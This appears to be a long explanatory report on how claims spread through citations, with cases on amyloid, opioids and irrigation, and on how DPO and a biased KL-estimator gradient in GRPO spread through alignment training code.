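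| Form | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation diversion | Cites a paper but changes its meaning | Three papers cited a study as confirming the claim, although it had found neither β amyloid nor its precursor in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two |
| Citation transmutation | Turns a hypothesis into a fact by citing it | One paper proposed that β amyloid deposits "may represent early changes"; a later one cited it for the fact that they come before other damage |
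| Dead end citation | Cites a paper that does not address the point | Nine of 37 citations on whether β amyloid appears first led to papers with no statement about timing |
| Back door invention | Presents abstracts as if they were full, reviewed papers | Seven papers did this, with 17 citations to 12 abstracts |

He also describes title invention, where a paper's title states an experimental result but the paper reports no such experiment. Small distortions could spread widely. Over the next ten years, the three citations in the first row of the table grew into 7,848 supportive paths.

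The distortions also appeared in grant proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Greenberg requested 27 of these proposals under freedom-of-information law and received nine. Eight of the nine contained citation bias or invention, and some used an invented fact to justify the proposed research.

To see how much bias alone mattered, he simulated a network in which papers that made the claim also acknowledged the critical data available at the time. A standard algorithm for finding the most influential points in a network then identified five of the six neglected papers as authorities. So the claim's apparent strength depended heavily on which papers people didn't cite.

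Greenberg did not test experimentally whether the claim is true. He also chose the claim himself, and judging whether a sentence supports it takes interpretation, though a colleague checked 17 per cent of the papers. He says only that the belief is "possibly" an information cascade, and that caution seems right. In the cascade model, people sensibly set aside their own evidence, whereas many researchers in this network may never have heard of the critical data, because no review mentioned it.

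This case, with its gap of 50 citations to two, is probably extreme. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* reports a real but much smaller bias in research on a chemical used in plastics, where papers reporting harm were 1.5 times more likely to be cited than those that did not.

*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* (Treasure, 2014) gives an example closer to Greenberg's. Treasure and his colleagues traced the citations in 51 studies of an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The only study that compared patients with and without the operation had received two citations, but 14 of the 51 studies cited a 1944 lecture on chest surgery that included one relevant case. Nothing in the lecture's title indicates this case, so a literature search would not have found it, and Treasure concludes that authors must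 have copied the reference from one another. He was not a neutral observer, since he had already challenged the operation in print, but the repeated reference is hard to explain in any other way.

### Five sentences on opioid addiction

In 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients who had received narcotic painkillers. For *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, Leung and colleagues (2017) looked up every later citation of the letter. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*, they found 608 citations up to March 2017. Of these, 72 per cent used the letter as evidence that opioid treatment seldom led to addiction, and 81 per cent did not mention that the patients were in hospital.

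Porter and Jick claimed no more than their records showed. Later writers dropped the most important condition, because a patient who takes a drug for a few days under a nurse's supervision is in a very different position from one who takes it at home for years. Some went much further, and CBS News quotes a paper that cited the letter to claim that such patients were "literally at no risk for addiction".

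Leung and colleagues believe that these citations contributed to the opioid crisis in North America by helping to reassure doctors. WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers Regrets That It Fed The Opioid Crisis* restated this as a claim that inaccurate versions of the letter "led to a dramatic increase" in prescribing, which shows how a cautious causal claim can become firmer when people repeat it.

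Citation counts can't establish even the cautious version. Citations of the letter more than doubled in 1996, when the painkiller OxyContin was new to the market, so opioid marketing may have increased both citations and prescriptions. David Juurlink, who led the analysis, told CBS News that the letter helped manufacturers persuade ordinary doctors that addiction was not a concern. If he is right, part of the damage came from people who explained the research to doctors while trying to sell them on a product.

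### Two famous numbers about irrigation

In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) applied Greenberg's method to the often-repeated claims that irrigation produces 40 per cent of the world's crops and accounts for 70 per cent of the fresh water people withdraw. They collected 3,693 documents from 1966 to 2024 that either contained one of these figures or had been cited as a source for one.

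Only about 1.5 per cent of the documents cited in support of the figures provided original data. Puy and colleagues report that about 80 per cent of citation paths for the food figure, and 60 per cent for the water figure, never reach original data. Half of these paths end at a document that gives the number without a source or data, and the other half end at one that doesn't contain the number. At least six documents cite the United Nations' *World Water Development Report 2014* for the 40 per cent figure, although the report does not contain it.

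The shares of 60 and 80 per cent are less exact than they look. The paper's formula divides the number of documents with at least one path to a dead end by the total number of documents in the network. A document with one path to real data and another to a dead end would therefore count, and a document that leads to both types of dead end would count twice when the shares for the two types are added together.

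A claim can remain weak even when its citations lead to a source with data. The most cited source for both figures is Aquastat, the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's database. Its data on irrigated grain cover only 47 countries, none in Europe or the Americas, and it has reused the same values since 1995.

Puy and colleagues also estimated the two percentages from the available datasets and models. They put irrigation's share of wheat and maize production between 18 and 50 per cent, with 80 per cent of their simulations below 40 per cent. They put its share of water withdrawals between 45 and 90 per cent, with most simulations between 70 and 85. So the food figure is probably too high and the water figure may be slightly low, but both are roughly right, even though people repeated them for decades on almost no evidence.

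Repetition sometimes made the claims more tentative. In 9 per cent of the paths a citation removed the hedge from a figure such as "up to 40%", but in about 8 per cent it added one. This looks more like carelessness than an effort to persuade.

### When following others is reasonable

In the worked example, a researcher who relies on her own experiment is wrong 30 per cent of the time, while one who follows the crowd is wrong 16 per cent of the time, so she is right to follow it. But later researchers are worse off, because they never learn what her experiment showed. Advice to ignore what is popular would be bad for most researchers. It would help more if they followed the crowd and also posted their own results.

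People may also have good reasons to use a popular method that are unrelated to the evidence. It probably has better-maintained code, more users to ask for help and more published results to compare with. Bikhchandani and colleagues treat such benefits as a separate cause of conformity, one that gets stronger as more people join, whereas a cascade stays fragile. As a rough test, if users switch within weeks of a careful negative result, they were probably following one another. If they accept the result but keep using the method, convenience is a likelier reason.

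Many citations give background and make little or no claim about evidence. Authors usually mention the irrigation figures in the first lines of a paper to explain why their topic matters, and the research that follows seldom depends on them. Someone who cites a tutorial to explain RLHF does not vouch for every result in it. Greenberg accepts that authors can have good reasons to cite a review, and counts the citation as amplification only when they cite the review for experimental results reported elsewhere. He also thinks many widely repeated claims rest on sound data.

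These are fair objections to treating every citation without data as a fault, but a claim deserves checking when somebody would act differently if it were false. Seventeen papers in Greenberg's network used the amyloid claim to justify experiments on animals or cells as models of the disease, and 31 of their 32 citations to primary data went to the four supportive papers. If the claim was wrong, those experiments may have modelled some other process. Similarly, the World Bank uses the 70 per cent figure to argue that farmers will have to give up water to cities and industry.

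### What a network for an alignment method would need

Greenberg could restrict his network to papers in PubMed, the main index of medical research. A network restricted in the same way would miss much of how an alignment method spread. A fuller network would have to start from one narrow claim, such as that the method matches PPO on a certain task with a model of a certain size, and include every version of the preprint, along with blog posts, newsletters, video transcripts, forum comments and the technical reports of released models.

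A diagram of how a claim spreads would also need to include library documentation, code comments and default settings. A programmer who copies a line of a loss function from a tutorial passes on a claim without citing anybody, and an error can spread in the same way. The arrows would therefore have to represent links, copied text and copied or imported code as well as citations.

A network meant to show where repetition has been mistaken for independent support would need to label each document with whether it reports a new experiment, on which model, and who ran it. It would make the same mistake if it counted Nathan Lambert's textbook, code and models as three independent endorsements. It would also need dates and old versions, because writers edit posts and researchers sometimes withdraw papers. Finally, it would need separate records of who noticed a method, who cited it and who used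 it.

Failures would be the hardest evidence to find. The six critical papers Greenberg found were neglected, but they were published. A researcher who tries a new training method for a week, sees no benefit and abandons it usually publishes nothing, and companies keep most of their training code private. A network built from public documents would therefore probably make almost any method look better supported than it is.

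Some of the tools already exist. *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology* provides a vocabulary for recording citations in a form that software can read. *Micropublications* proposes a format for citing individual claims together with the data and methods behind them, partly in response to Greenberg's work. Researchers have tried a related format on claims about how many physicians die by suicide, and *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews of "Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications"* reports that they could not identify a single primary source.

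Nobody appears to have published such a network for an alignment method. GitScholar and the counts of repositories that acknowledge one another's code connect papers or projects, but they don't record which claim passed between them. Building a network for one claim would be laborious but feasible. Puy and colleagues checked more than 6,000 search results for their two claims. Language models could now do much of the first reading, but people would need to check the results closely, because the models tend to make claims broader or firmer, which is one of the distortions the network would have to detect.

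## Why did direct preference optimization become so common in open models?

Nobody has mapped how claims about an alignment method spread, but the spread of direct preference optimization (DPO) can be traced through dated posts, talks and model releases. Six researchers at Stanford posted the DPO preprint on 29 May 2023. People were arguing about it by June, but nobody released a notable model trained with it until the autumn. By June 2024, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al.) described DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO) as the two most popular algorithms for learning from preferences. DPO was especially common in open models, whose weights anyone can download.

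### Replacing the reward model with algebra

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual RLHF objective, which balances a high reward against drift from the reference model. For one prompt x, the best policy π maximises the average, over its own responses y, of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Developers normally search for this policy with PPO, but a little algebra gives it directly. The two terms combine into

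−β log [π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))].

The denominator is the reference model's probability for a response, scaled up or down according to the reward. These scaled values don't add up to 1, as probabilities must, so we divide each by their sum, Z(x). The objective then equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and the rescaled distribution. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is the rescaled distribution itself:

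π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Suppose there are only two possible responses, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0, and the reference model gives each a 50 per cent probability. With β at 1, the scaled values are 1.36 for A and 0.50 for B, so their sum, Z, is 1.86 and the best policy chooses A 73 per cent of the time. With β at 0.1, it chooses A more than 99.99 per cent of the time, because the penalty for departing from the reference model is much weaker.

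For a real language model nobody can compute Z(x), which is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues get round this by solving the formula for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

In the example, log Z is 0.62. Adding it to the first term gives a reward of 1 for response A (0.38 + 0.62) and 0 for response B (−0.62 + 0.62). A policy and its reference model therefore determine the reward for which the policy is optimal, up to a constant for each prompt. The constant doesn't matter because, in the standard model of preferences, an annotator's choice depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and log Z cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

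What remains is a loss that developers can compute from a preference pair. If y_w is the answer the annotator preferred and y_l the one they rejected, the loss is

−log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Minimising the DPO loss trains the policy without a separate reward model and without generating text during training. The algebra is exact, but it describes the optimal policy, and training on a limited set of preference pairs isn't guaranteed to reach it.

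### One pair, and how the preferred answer can lose

In this example, the request is to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and the annotator prefers the simple answer to the technical one. The log-probabilities below are invented, and β is 0.1.

| State of the policy | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | β × (change in preferred − change in rejected) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (same as reference) | −40 | −35 | 0 | 0.69 |
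| Preferred rises, rejected falls | −38 | −41 | 0.1 × (2 + 6) = 0.8 | 0.37 |
| Both fall | −43 | −55 | 0.1 × (−3 + 20) = 1.7 | 0.17 |

At the start the policy is a copy of the reference model, so the formula gives the preferred answer a 50 per cent chance of winning. In the second row, as a developer would hope, that chance has risen to 69 per cent and the simple answer has become about seven times as likely as before.

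The third row has the lowest loss, although the preferred answer is now about 20 times less likely than at the start. The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, so training can reduce it by making the rejected answer's probability fall faster than the preferred answer's. Each training step pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, but both answers pass through the same network and often share much of their wording, so pushing the rejected answer down hard can also lower the preferred one.

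This also happens in real training. In *Lecture 6* of his 2026 course, Lambert gives the example of a small model, Olmo 1B, where the gap between preferred and rejected answers widened while the log-probability of the preferred answers could still drift down. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for DPO in the company's TRL library, the gap typically grows because the rejected answer becomes less likely, not because the preferred one becomes more likely.

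The lost probability has to go to other responses. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example with three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of 0, and the data contain a single pair in which the first beats the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum as soon as the second response has a probability of 0, so a policy that gives the first response 0.1 and the third 0.9 has the same loss as one that always gives the first. PPO could not arrive at the 0.1/0.9 policy, because it samples the policy's own responses and the KL penalty on the third response would be infinite.

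This example shows what the loss permits rather than what usually happens, because a real language model hardly ever gives a response a probability of exactly 0. A fall in the preferred answer's probability is also not always a fault. The formula for the best policy lowers the probability of any response with a reward below β log Z, which is right if the annotator chose the better of two mediocre answers. The weakness is that the pairs contain no information about where the probability should go instead.

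### A summer of attention and few models

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. When the models summarised Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated the DPO summaries above human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO. For dialogue, the researchers tried a PPO model that another group had published, couldn't get it to beat the base model, and used a different method as a stand-in for PPO. They left tests on larger models to future work. A reader in June 2023 had good reason to try DPO but not much reason to abandon PPO for large models.

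Software support came quickly. By 30 August 2023, when the data company Argilla and its partner MantisNLP published *RLHF and alternatives*, TRL already had a DPO trainer. The post explained the trainer's inputs and described the idea behind DPO well enough, but it was less reliable on practical details. It told readers to use the model from before supervised fine-tuning as the reference, whereas Rafailov and colleagues use the fine-tuned model whenever one is available. Code that followed this advice would still have run, but it would have measured drift from a model that had not yet learnt to answer requests.

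The post also repeated the preprint's claim that DPO removes the need for extensive tuning, and it didn't recommend a learning rate, which turned out to matter a great deal. TRL users set the learning rate through the general training settings of Hugging Face's main library, where the default is now 5e-5 (0.00005). If the default was the same in 2023, a reader who kept it trained at 100 times the rate that later worked.

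Two models changed people's minds about direct preference optimization that autumn. Hugging Face's Zephyr-β, a 7-billion-parameter model, started from Mistral 7B and learnt from UltraFeedback, a new set of about 60,000 comparisons in which GPT-4 had rated the answers. Its developers used a learning rate of 5e-7. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *RLHF progress* that many practitioners usually defaulted to 3e-4, which is 600 times higher. The Allen Institute for AI then copied Zephyr's settings for the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 2, wrote that this was the first time in his career that a first run had succeeded.

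In *Life after DPO*, the slides for a Stanford lecture, Lambert (2024) credits Zephyr's team with discovering these "weird low learning rates". But an appendix in the current version of the DPO paper, revised in 2024, gives a default of 1e-6, only twice Zephyr's rate. If the first version gave it too, a nearly correct setting was available all summer, and people either missed it or didn't believe it applied to their larger models.

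The evidence that Zephyr and Tülu 2 were breakthroughs had problems. The main tests, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, are scored by GPT-4, which had also rated the training data. Some questions from TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, had ended up in UltraFeedback. Both models also scored much lower on a multilingual question-answering test after DPO. Lambert reported all this at the time, and added that Tülu 2's developers had really done only one run, which took several weeks.

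### The debate came after the models

On 21 November, Raj Ammanabrolu, a professor who had worked on RLHF for years, reopened the argument on X, writing that DPO was poorly suited to initial training on real data because it involves no exploration and no explicit reward. Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* logs the next eleven days. Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, replied on 24 November with a one-page note on modifications. Rafailov posted a long thread on 27 November about experiments the field still needed. On 29 November, Sasha Rush asked whether PPO was necessary for RLHF, which started another long argument and produced a popular meme.

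One of the topics was identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO from Google DeepMind. Its inventors had pointed out that DPO still assumes a numerical reward can stand in for people's pairwise choices, and that DPO can overfit as a result. On the evening of 1 December, Sharma posted a comparison of DPO, IPO and a third variant on dialogue data, in which all three performed about equally well. The next day, Mitchell posted results on answer length that contradicted what people had assumed.

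The exchange was a fast and open form of review, and it produced new experiments within days. But the method's main defenders were its inventors, and the exchange came too late to influence the first adopters. Lambert's slides credit Tülu 2 with starting the argument "for real". In this case, adoption led to discussion of the method at least as much as the reverse.

Andrew Ng, whose company DeepLearning.AI teaches machine learning online, praised the DPO paper in his newsletter in early January 2024. In *AI Discovers New Antibiotics, OpenAI Revamps Safety, Researchers Define AGI*, Ng (2024) wrote that he felt like giving its authors a standing ovation after finishing it. He called DPO a much simpler alternative to RLHF and was "cautiously optimistic" that it would have a huge impact.

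Ng also wrote that the researchers had shown DPO to be better at RLHF's objective than most implementations of RLHF, which is a broader claim than the evidence supports. The paper tests that objective directly in one experiment, where GPT-2-large, a small model even then, continued film reviews and a classifier scored how positive the continuations were. DPO beat the versions of PPO that the researchers ran, but they did not test most implementations of RLHF. Ng did caution that the work had not yet stood the test of time.

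Ng's letter can't have started DPO's rise, since he mentions that Mistral had already used DPO for Mixtral, one of the strongest open models. He may well have introduced DPO to engineers who don't follow arguments on X. The DPO paper had also just appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where it was among the best papers, according to Phan's *Post fine-tuning LLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*. Because the conference, the letter and Mixtral came within weeks of one another, a rise in DPO models in early 2024 would be weak evidence of Ng's own influence.

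### Which cause fits the dates?

People most often explain DPO's popularity by its simplicity. The loss takes four to six lines of code in an existing training program. Developers don't have to train a reward model, and they avoid PPO's slowest step, generating new answers during training. PPO can also need a huge amount of hardware. Lambert recalls that a 70-billion-parameter policy and a reward model of the same size could barely fit on a large cluster of Google's chips.

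But DPO needed as little code and compute in June as it did in November, so simplicity alone can't explain the timing. It does explain why so many groups could try the method, and why it spread so fast once one group had made it work.

The availability of data fits the timing better, because the UltraFeedback dataset appeared only in October 2023. Ivison and colleagues later measured how much the choice of data matters by training the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on 14 datasets. Before this training, the model's average score over their benchmarks was 56.8. The better version of UltraFeedback raised it to 61.0, and the best set of purely human comparisons raised it to 58.1. One set of votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers compare chatbots, lowered it to 51.5, mainly because the model became much less safe. Much of the apparent advance in method therefore probably came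 from better data.

UltraFeedback also worked for PPO, which scored 62.2 with it in the same study, slightly above DPO. The dataset therefore helps explain why Zephyr and Tülu 2 were good, but not why they were trained with DPO. Lambert suggested an answer in December 2023, when he wrote that it seemed "up to chance that the models that broke through are with DPO". He also pointed to the luck of having UltraFeedback and a method that was easy to implement.

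The best evidence that luck helped DPO spread is Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model that came out within weeks of Tülu 2. Its developers trained it with a method related to PPO and their own dataset. It scored 8.09 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.34 for Zephyr and 7.89 for the much larger Tülu 2. They also tried DPO and saw no significant improvement, possibly because their starting model had already received similar training. If Starling had come out two months earlier, open developers might have spent 2024 inventing variants of PPO.

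Chance may have helped DPO spread, but its role was probably limited. People could copy Zephyr's DPO recipe in a weekend, whereas PPO required a good reward model and a lot of patience. StableVicuna, an open model trained with PPO, came out a month before the DPO preprint but started no trend. In September 2023, the 70-billion-parameter Xwin-LM became the first model to beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Its developers said they had used RLHF but published no details, so nobody could repeat their work. Good results seem to have led others to adopt a method only when they could copy the settings.

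### What the delay implies

Four or more months passed between the preprint and the first influential models. If a clear explanation were enough to get a method adopted, adoption should have started in the summer, when the idea was already widely known and a popular library included the code. The early explanations conveyed why the loss was correct, but users still lacked a good dataset and a good value for one numerical setting, which can't be derived from the mathematics.

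This suggests distinguishing people who explain an idea from people who publish a working recipe, even if both do it in a blog post. Tülu 2's developers copied a recipe. Hugging Face's Lewis Tunstall and Edward Beeching later taught a DPO workshop with a notebook based on Zephyr. One participant asked for help with the notebook on DeepLearning.AI's forum, in the thread *Fine-tune a SFT model with direct preference optimization (DPO) Notebook*. The program had stopped with an error because two settings were in the wrong place. But the learning rate was already filled in, at a value suited to a lighter form of training, so the participant could get it right without knowing it had ever been a problem.

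The delay is also compatible with a larger role for explainers. Some of it was the time it takes to train and release a model. Researchers would also normally abandon a method that gave mediocre results for four months. Lambert wrote in November 2023 that many groups had badly wanted DPO to work, and that he and others kept asking when someone would use it in a large model. Posts and arguments may have kept people trying until somebody found the right settings. Testing this would require knowing how many groups tried DPO that summer and gave up.

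Once the settings were known, TRL's maintainers built them into the library. Its DPO trainer now has a default learning rate of 1e-6, and the opening example uses UltraFeedback. A newcomer who has never read a post about DPO can keep the defaults and still benefit from what people learnt in 2023. The example also steers newcomers towards UltraFeedback, whether or not it suits their purpose.

### The historians were also the builders

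Much of this history comes from Lambert, who helped develop Tülu 2 and so had an interest in presenting that autumn as a turning point. Hugging Face released Zephyr, maintains TRL and taught the workshop, while Ng's company ran the forum where people discussed it. A few connected people and organisations therefore supplied the model, the code, the lessons and most of the history.

There are still reasons to trust the main outline. Lambert wrote his two newsletter posts within weeks of the events, and the log of the debate contains dates and names that others could check. He also publicised evidence against the method his team had just used, including Starling's results and an Nvidia comparison in which PPO slightly outperformed DPO, though he pointed out that Nvidia had trained DPO at a learning rate of 9e-6, 18 times Zephyr's. He also co-wrote the study by Ivison and colleagues, which found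 that PPO beat DPO on the team's own model.

His explanation of the causes needs more caution. People who build models notice learning rates and datasets, but are less likely to notice that a colleague tried DPO because of a post or a meme. Nobody seems to have asked the developers who adopted DPO in early 2024 where they first heard of it.

### The comparisons with PPO

Careful comparisons of DPO and PPO were published in 2024, after many developers had already chosen a method. In April, Xu and colleagues compared the two on dialogue, safety and programming, and PPO did better overall on each. For programming, they also used an iterative form of DPO, in which the model generates new answers and learns from new comparisons between them. In June, Ivison and colleagues compared both methods on each of five datasets, using the same data for both.

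| Comparison | Measure | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Preferred to a human-written summary | 61% | 57% |
| Xu and colleagues, dialogue | Wins when GPT-4 compares the two (28% ties) | 30% | 42% |
| Xu and colleagues, safety | Safe answers | 95.8% | 99.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, introductory programming problems | Solved within five attempts | 34.2% (iterative) | 44.4% |
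| Xu and colleagues, competition programming | Solved with ten submissions chosen from 1,000 attempts | 0.0% (3.2% iterative) | 22.4% |
| Ivison and colleagues, 11 benchmarks | Average over five datasets | 57.7 | 58.4 |

The zero is hard to interpret. The model solved 15.2 per cent of the competition problems before DPO, and afterwards it produced many meaningless snippets of code. Training seems to have broken down, perhaps because of the weakness described above or a bad setting. PPO also had an advantage, because it could run the model's own programs against test cases, while DPO learnt only from correct and incorrect programs in an existing collection. But the iterative version of DPO did get feedback on the model's own programs, and it still made the model worse.

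Xu and colleagues had to tune PPO carefully to get these results. With a small batch size and without two other adjustments, PPO solved only 18.0 per cent of the introductory problems, compared with the 38.6 per cent the model solved before this training. A group that tried PPO in 2023 without careful tuning could reasonably have concluded that it was useless. In these early comparisons, the winning method was often the one the researchers had tuned more carefully.

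Ivison and colleagues give a better idea of the typical difference, which was 0.7 points in PPO's favour. PPO was ahead on coding with all five datasets, by an average of 2.9 points. It also led on safety by an average of 2.3 points, but almost all of that lead comes from the Chatbot Arena data, where DPO made the model much less safe than PPO did. With the other four datasets, DPO was very slightly safer. DPO was ahead on truthfulness by 2.5 points. The abstract gives only the largest gaps, reporting that PPO was better by "up to" 2.5 per cent in maths and 1.2 per cent in general domains.

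Choosing DPO in 2024 was therefore defensible for most small groups. They lost less than a point on average, and rather more on code, but training was much simpler. Developers with a lot of computing power had less reason to accept the lower scores.

### Where DPO stands now

DPO was also easy to modify because its loss takes only four lines of code. The TRL library offers 15 settings for the loss, most of them from papers proposing a variant. Lambert thinks the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data, and that many of these papers made only minor changes.

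Geng and Lambert's slides *Research in the Wild* (July 2026) describe an experiment with a model that solved 76.0 per cent of a set of school maths problems. Training it to imitate answers from a model of about the same ability lowered its score to 70.3 per cent, and imitating a much weaker model lowered it to 46.4 per cent. But DPO raised the score to 81.5 per cent when the similar model's answers were used as the preferred ones and the much weaker model's as the rejected ones. The gap in quality between the answers in a pair seems to matter more than how good the preferred one is, which is consistent with the DPO loss, since it depends only on a difference between the two answers.

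The Allen Institute used this idea in Olmo 3, released in late 2025. Its developers deliberately had weak models generate some of the answers, and used the worst answer as the rejected one. Hugging Face used a similar method for SmolLM3.

Several open models from 2025 use DPO as one stage of training. In Lambert's survey of recent recipes, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 used it on written-out reasoning after supervised fine-tuning, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 combined it with a second loss. Liquid AI's LFM2 used a version that corrects for answer length, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether each answer is right. Verifiable rewards suit maths and code, where PPO had already done better in 2024, and they reduce the need for preference pairs.

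DPO's contribution to these models has become harder to determine because the training stages affect one another. Geng and Lambert report that one fine-tuned version of a model could be worse than another but end up much better after DPO. A team that kept only the best version at each stage would have discarded the one that led to the better final model.

Little is documented about the use of DPO in commercial models. Meta used it in Llama 3, as Phan notes, and Mistral used it in Mixtral, but both companies released the weights. In November 2023, Lambert had not heard of any model sold only through an online service that used DPO, and he knew of at least one company that had tried it and decided against it. In 2026, he held that DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories now have the resources for methods that can produce better models.

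## How did a formula from a blog post become a common error in alignment training code?

DPO's users copied a recipe, including a learning rate that they could not have derived from the mathematics. Developers who stayed with reinforcement learning copied one line of code, which estimates the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. It comes from a 2020 post on the website of John Schulman, first author of the paper that introduced PPO. His formula is correct for the purpose he described, but other people used it for another purpose, where it gives the wrong answer on average. Software libraries included this use, so anyone who installed them got it too.

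### Three ways to estimate a divergence

Training code estimates the KL divergence by averaging a formula over a sample of the policy's responses. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three such formulas. For a response y, let u be the reference model's probability divided by the policy's, π_ref(y)/π(y). Then

k1 = −log u

k2 = ½ (log u)²

k3 = u − 1 − log u.

k1 follows the definition of the KL divergence, so its average over many responses is exactly right. Statisticians call such an estimator unbiased. But its individual values scatter widely, and they are negative for every response that the reference model finds more likely than the policy does. k2 is never negative and scatters much less, but its average is slightly off. Schulman had used k2 in his own code and wrote the post to explain why it works.

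k3 is k1 with u − 1 added. Over the policy's own responses, the average of u is the sum of π(y) · π_ref(y)/π(y), which is just the sum of the reference model's probabilities, or 1. So u − 1 averages zero and can't shift the estimate. It tends to be high when k1 is low, however, so much of the noise cancels.

Schulman tested the formulas on two bell curves of the same width, drawing 10 million samples from one to estimate its divergence from the other. The table shows each formula's bias and the standard deviation of its single-sample estimates, both as multiples of the true divergence.

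| Estimator | Bias, true KL 0.005 | Standard deviation, true KL 0.005 | Bias, true KL 0.5 | Standard deviation, true KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

A programmer would need roughly 40,000 samples with k1, or 200 with k3, to measure the smaller divergence to within about 10 per cent. Schulman concluded that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator", and he was right when the goal is to estimate a value. He mentions one use in reinforcement learning, as a diagnostic number that researchers watch while a model trains. He doesn't discuss training a model to make the estimate smaller.

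### How the formula entered GRPO

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve maths problems. PPO needs an extra network to predict how well a response will score, and that network takes up a lot of memory. GRPO replaces the prediction with a comparison. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets an "advantage" of

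(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If two of four answers are right and earn a reward of 1, and the other two earn 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training makes the words of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, using PPO's limit on how far a single update can move the policy.

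DeepSeek's researchers also changed the KL penalty in two ways. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), developers of earlier RLHF systems, including InstructGPT, estimated the penalty with k1 and subtracted it from the reward. In GRPO, the penalty is estimated with k3 and goes directly into the loss, which the training software differentiates to compute the model's updates. *DeepSeekMath* credits Schulman and calls k3 an "unbiased estimator", which is true of its value. But the software now needed the gradient of k3, and Schulman's post does not show that the gradient is unbiased too.

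GRPO became popular after DeepSeek used it for its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and the formula spread with it. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual page for GRPO in the TRL library, gives k3 as the estimate of the KL divergence. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, also found losses that differentiate a KL estimate in Open Instruct, the Allen Institute's library, and in the pseudocode or code of several later papers. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a review of the field, repeats the claim that GRPO's estimate is unbiased. The term apparently remained after peer review, since Shah and colleagues cite the *Nature* version of the R1 paper as an example of its use.

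Citations of the post became less accurate as the formula spread. Hugging Face cites "Schulman et al.", although the post has one author, and Tang and Munos misdate the post to 2017. These errors are harmless, but they suggest that people often used the formula without checking the original post.

### Why a correct value can have a wrong gradient

A gradient tells the software how the loss would change if it nudged each of the model's parameters. The problem with k3 already appears in a model that can give only two answers. Suppose the policy gives the first answer with probability p and the reference model gives it with probability r. The software controls p through its logit, log(p/(1 − p)). The KL divergence is

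p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r)),

and its gradient with respect to the logit of p is

p(1 − p) · [logit(p) − logit(r)].

With p at 0.5 and r at 0.999, the divergence is 2.76 and the gradient is about −1.73. Because the gradient is negative, raising the logit lowers the divergence, so the penalty should push the policy towards the first answer.

Now estimate the same divergence by sampling. k3 is 0.31 when the policy gives the first answer and 5.22 when it gives the second. Each happens half the time, so the average is 2.76, which is correct. Raising the logit would lower this average in two ways. It would change the value of k3 for each answer, and it would make the second answer, with its large penalty, rarer. In symbols,

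gradient of the average of k = average of (gradient of k) + average of (k × gradient of log π).

The software computes only the first part. It treats the policy's answer as fixed data and does not account for the fact that a slightly different policy would have produced that answer less often. In this example the first part is −0.499 and the omitted part is −1.228.

For k1, the first part always averages to zero. When p is 0.5, for example, the first answer contributes +0.5 and the second −0.5. A developer who puts k1 in the loss therefore adds noise but no KL penalty.

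| Policy p | Reference r | True gradient | k3 in the loss | k1 in the loss | k2 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.999 | −1.73 | −0.499 | 0 | −1.73 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | −0.0502 | −0.0500 | 0 | −0.0502 |

Of the three estimators, only k2 has the correct gradient when used directly in the loss (last column), even though it is the only one whose value is biased.

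In the second row, k3's average gradient is about eleven times too large, and nearly all of it comes from a rare event. The policy gives its most likely answer in 99 samples out of 100, where the gradient is about 0.005, but in the remaining sample the gradient is 48.5. A small batch will therefore usually contain almost no penalty and occasionally a very large one.

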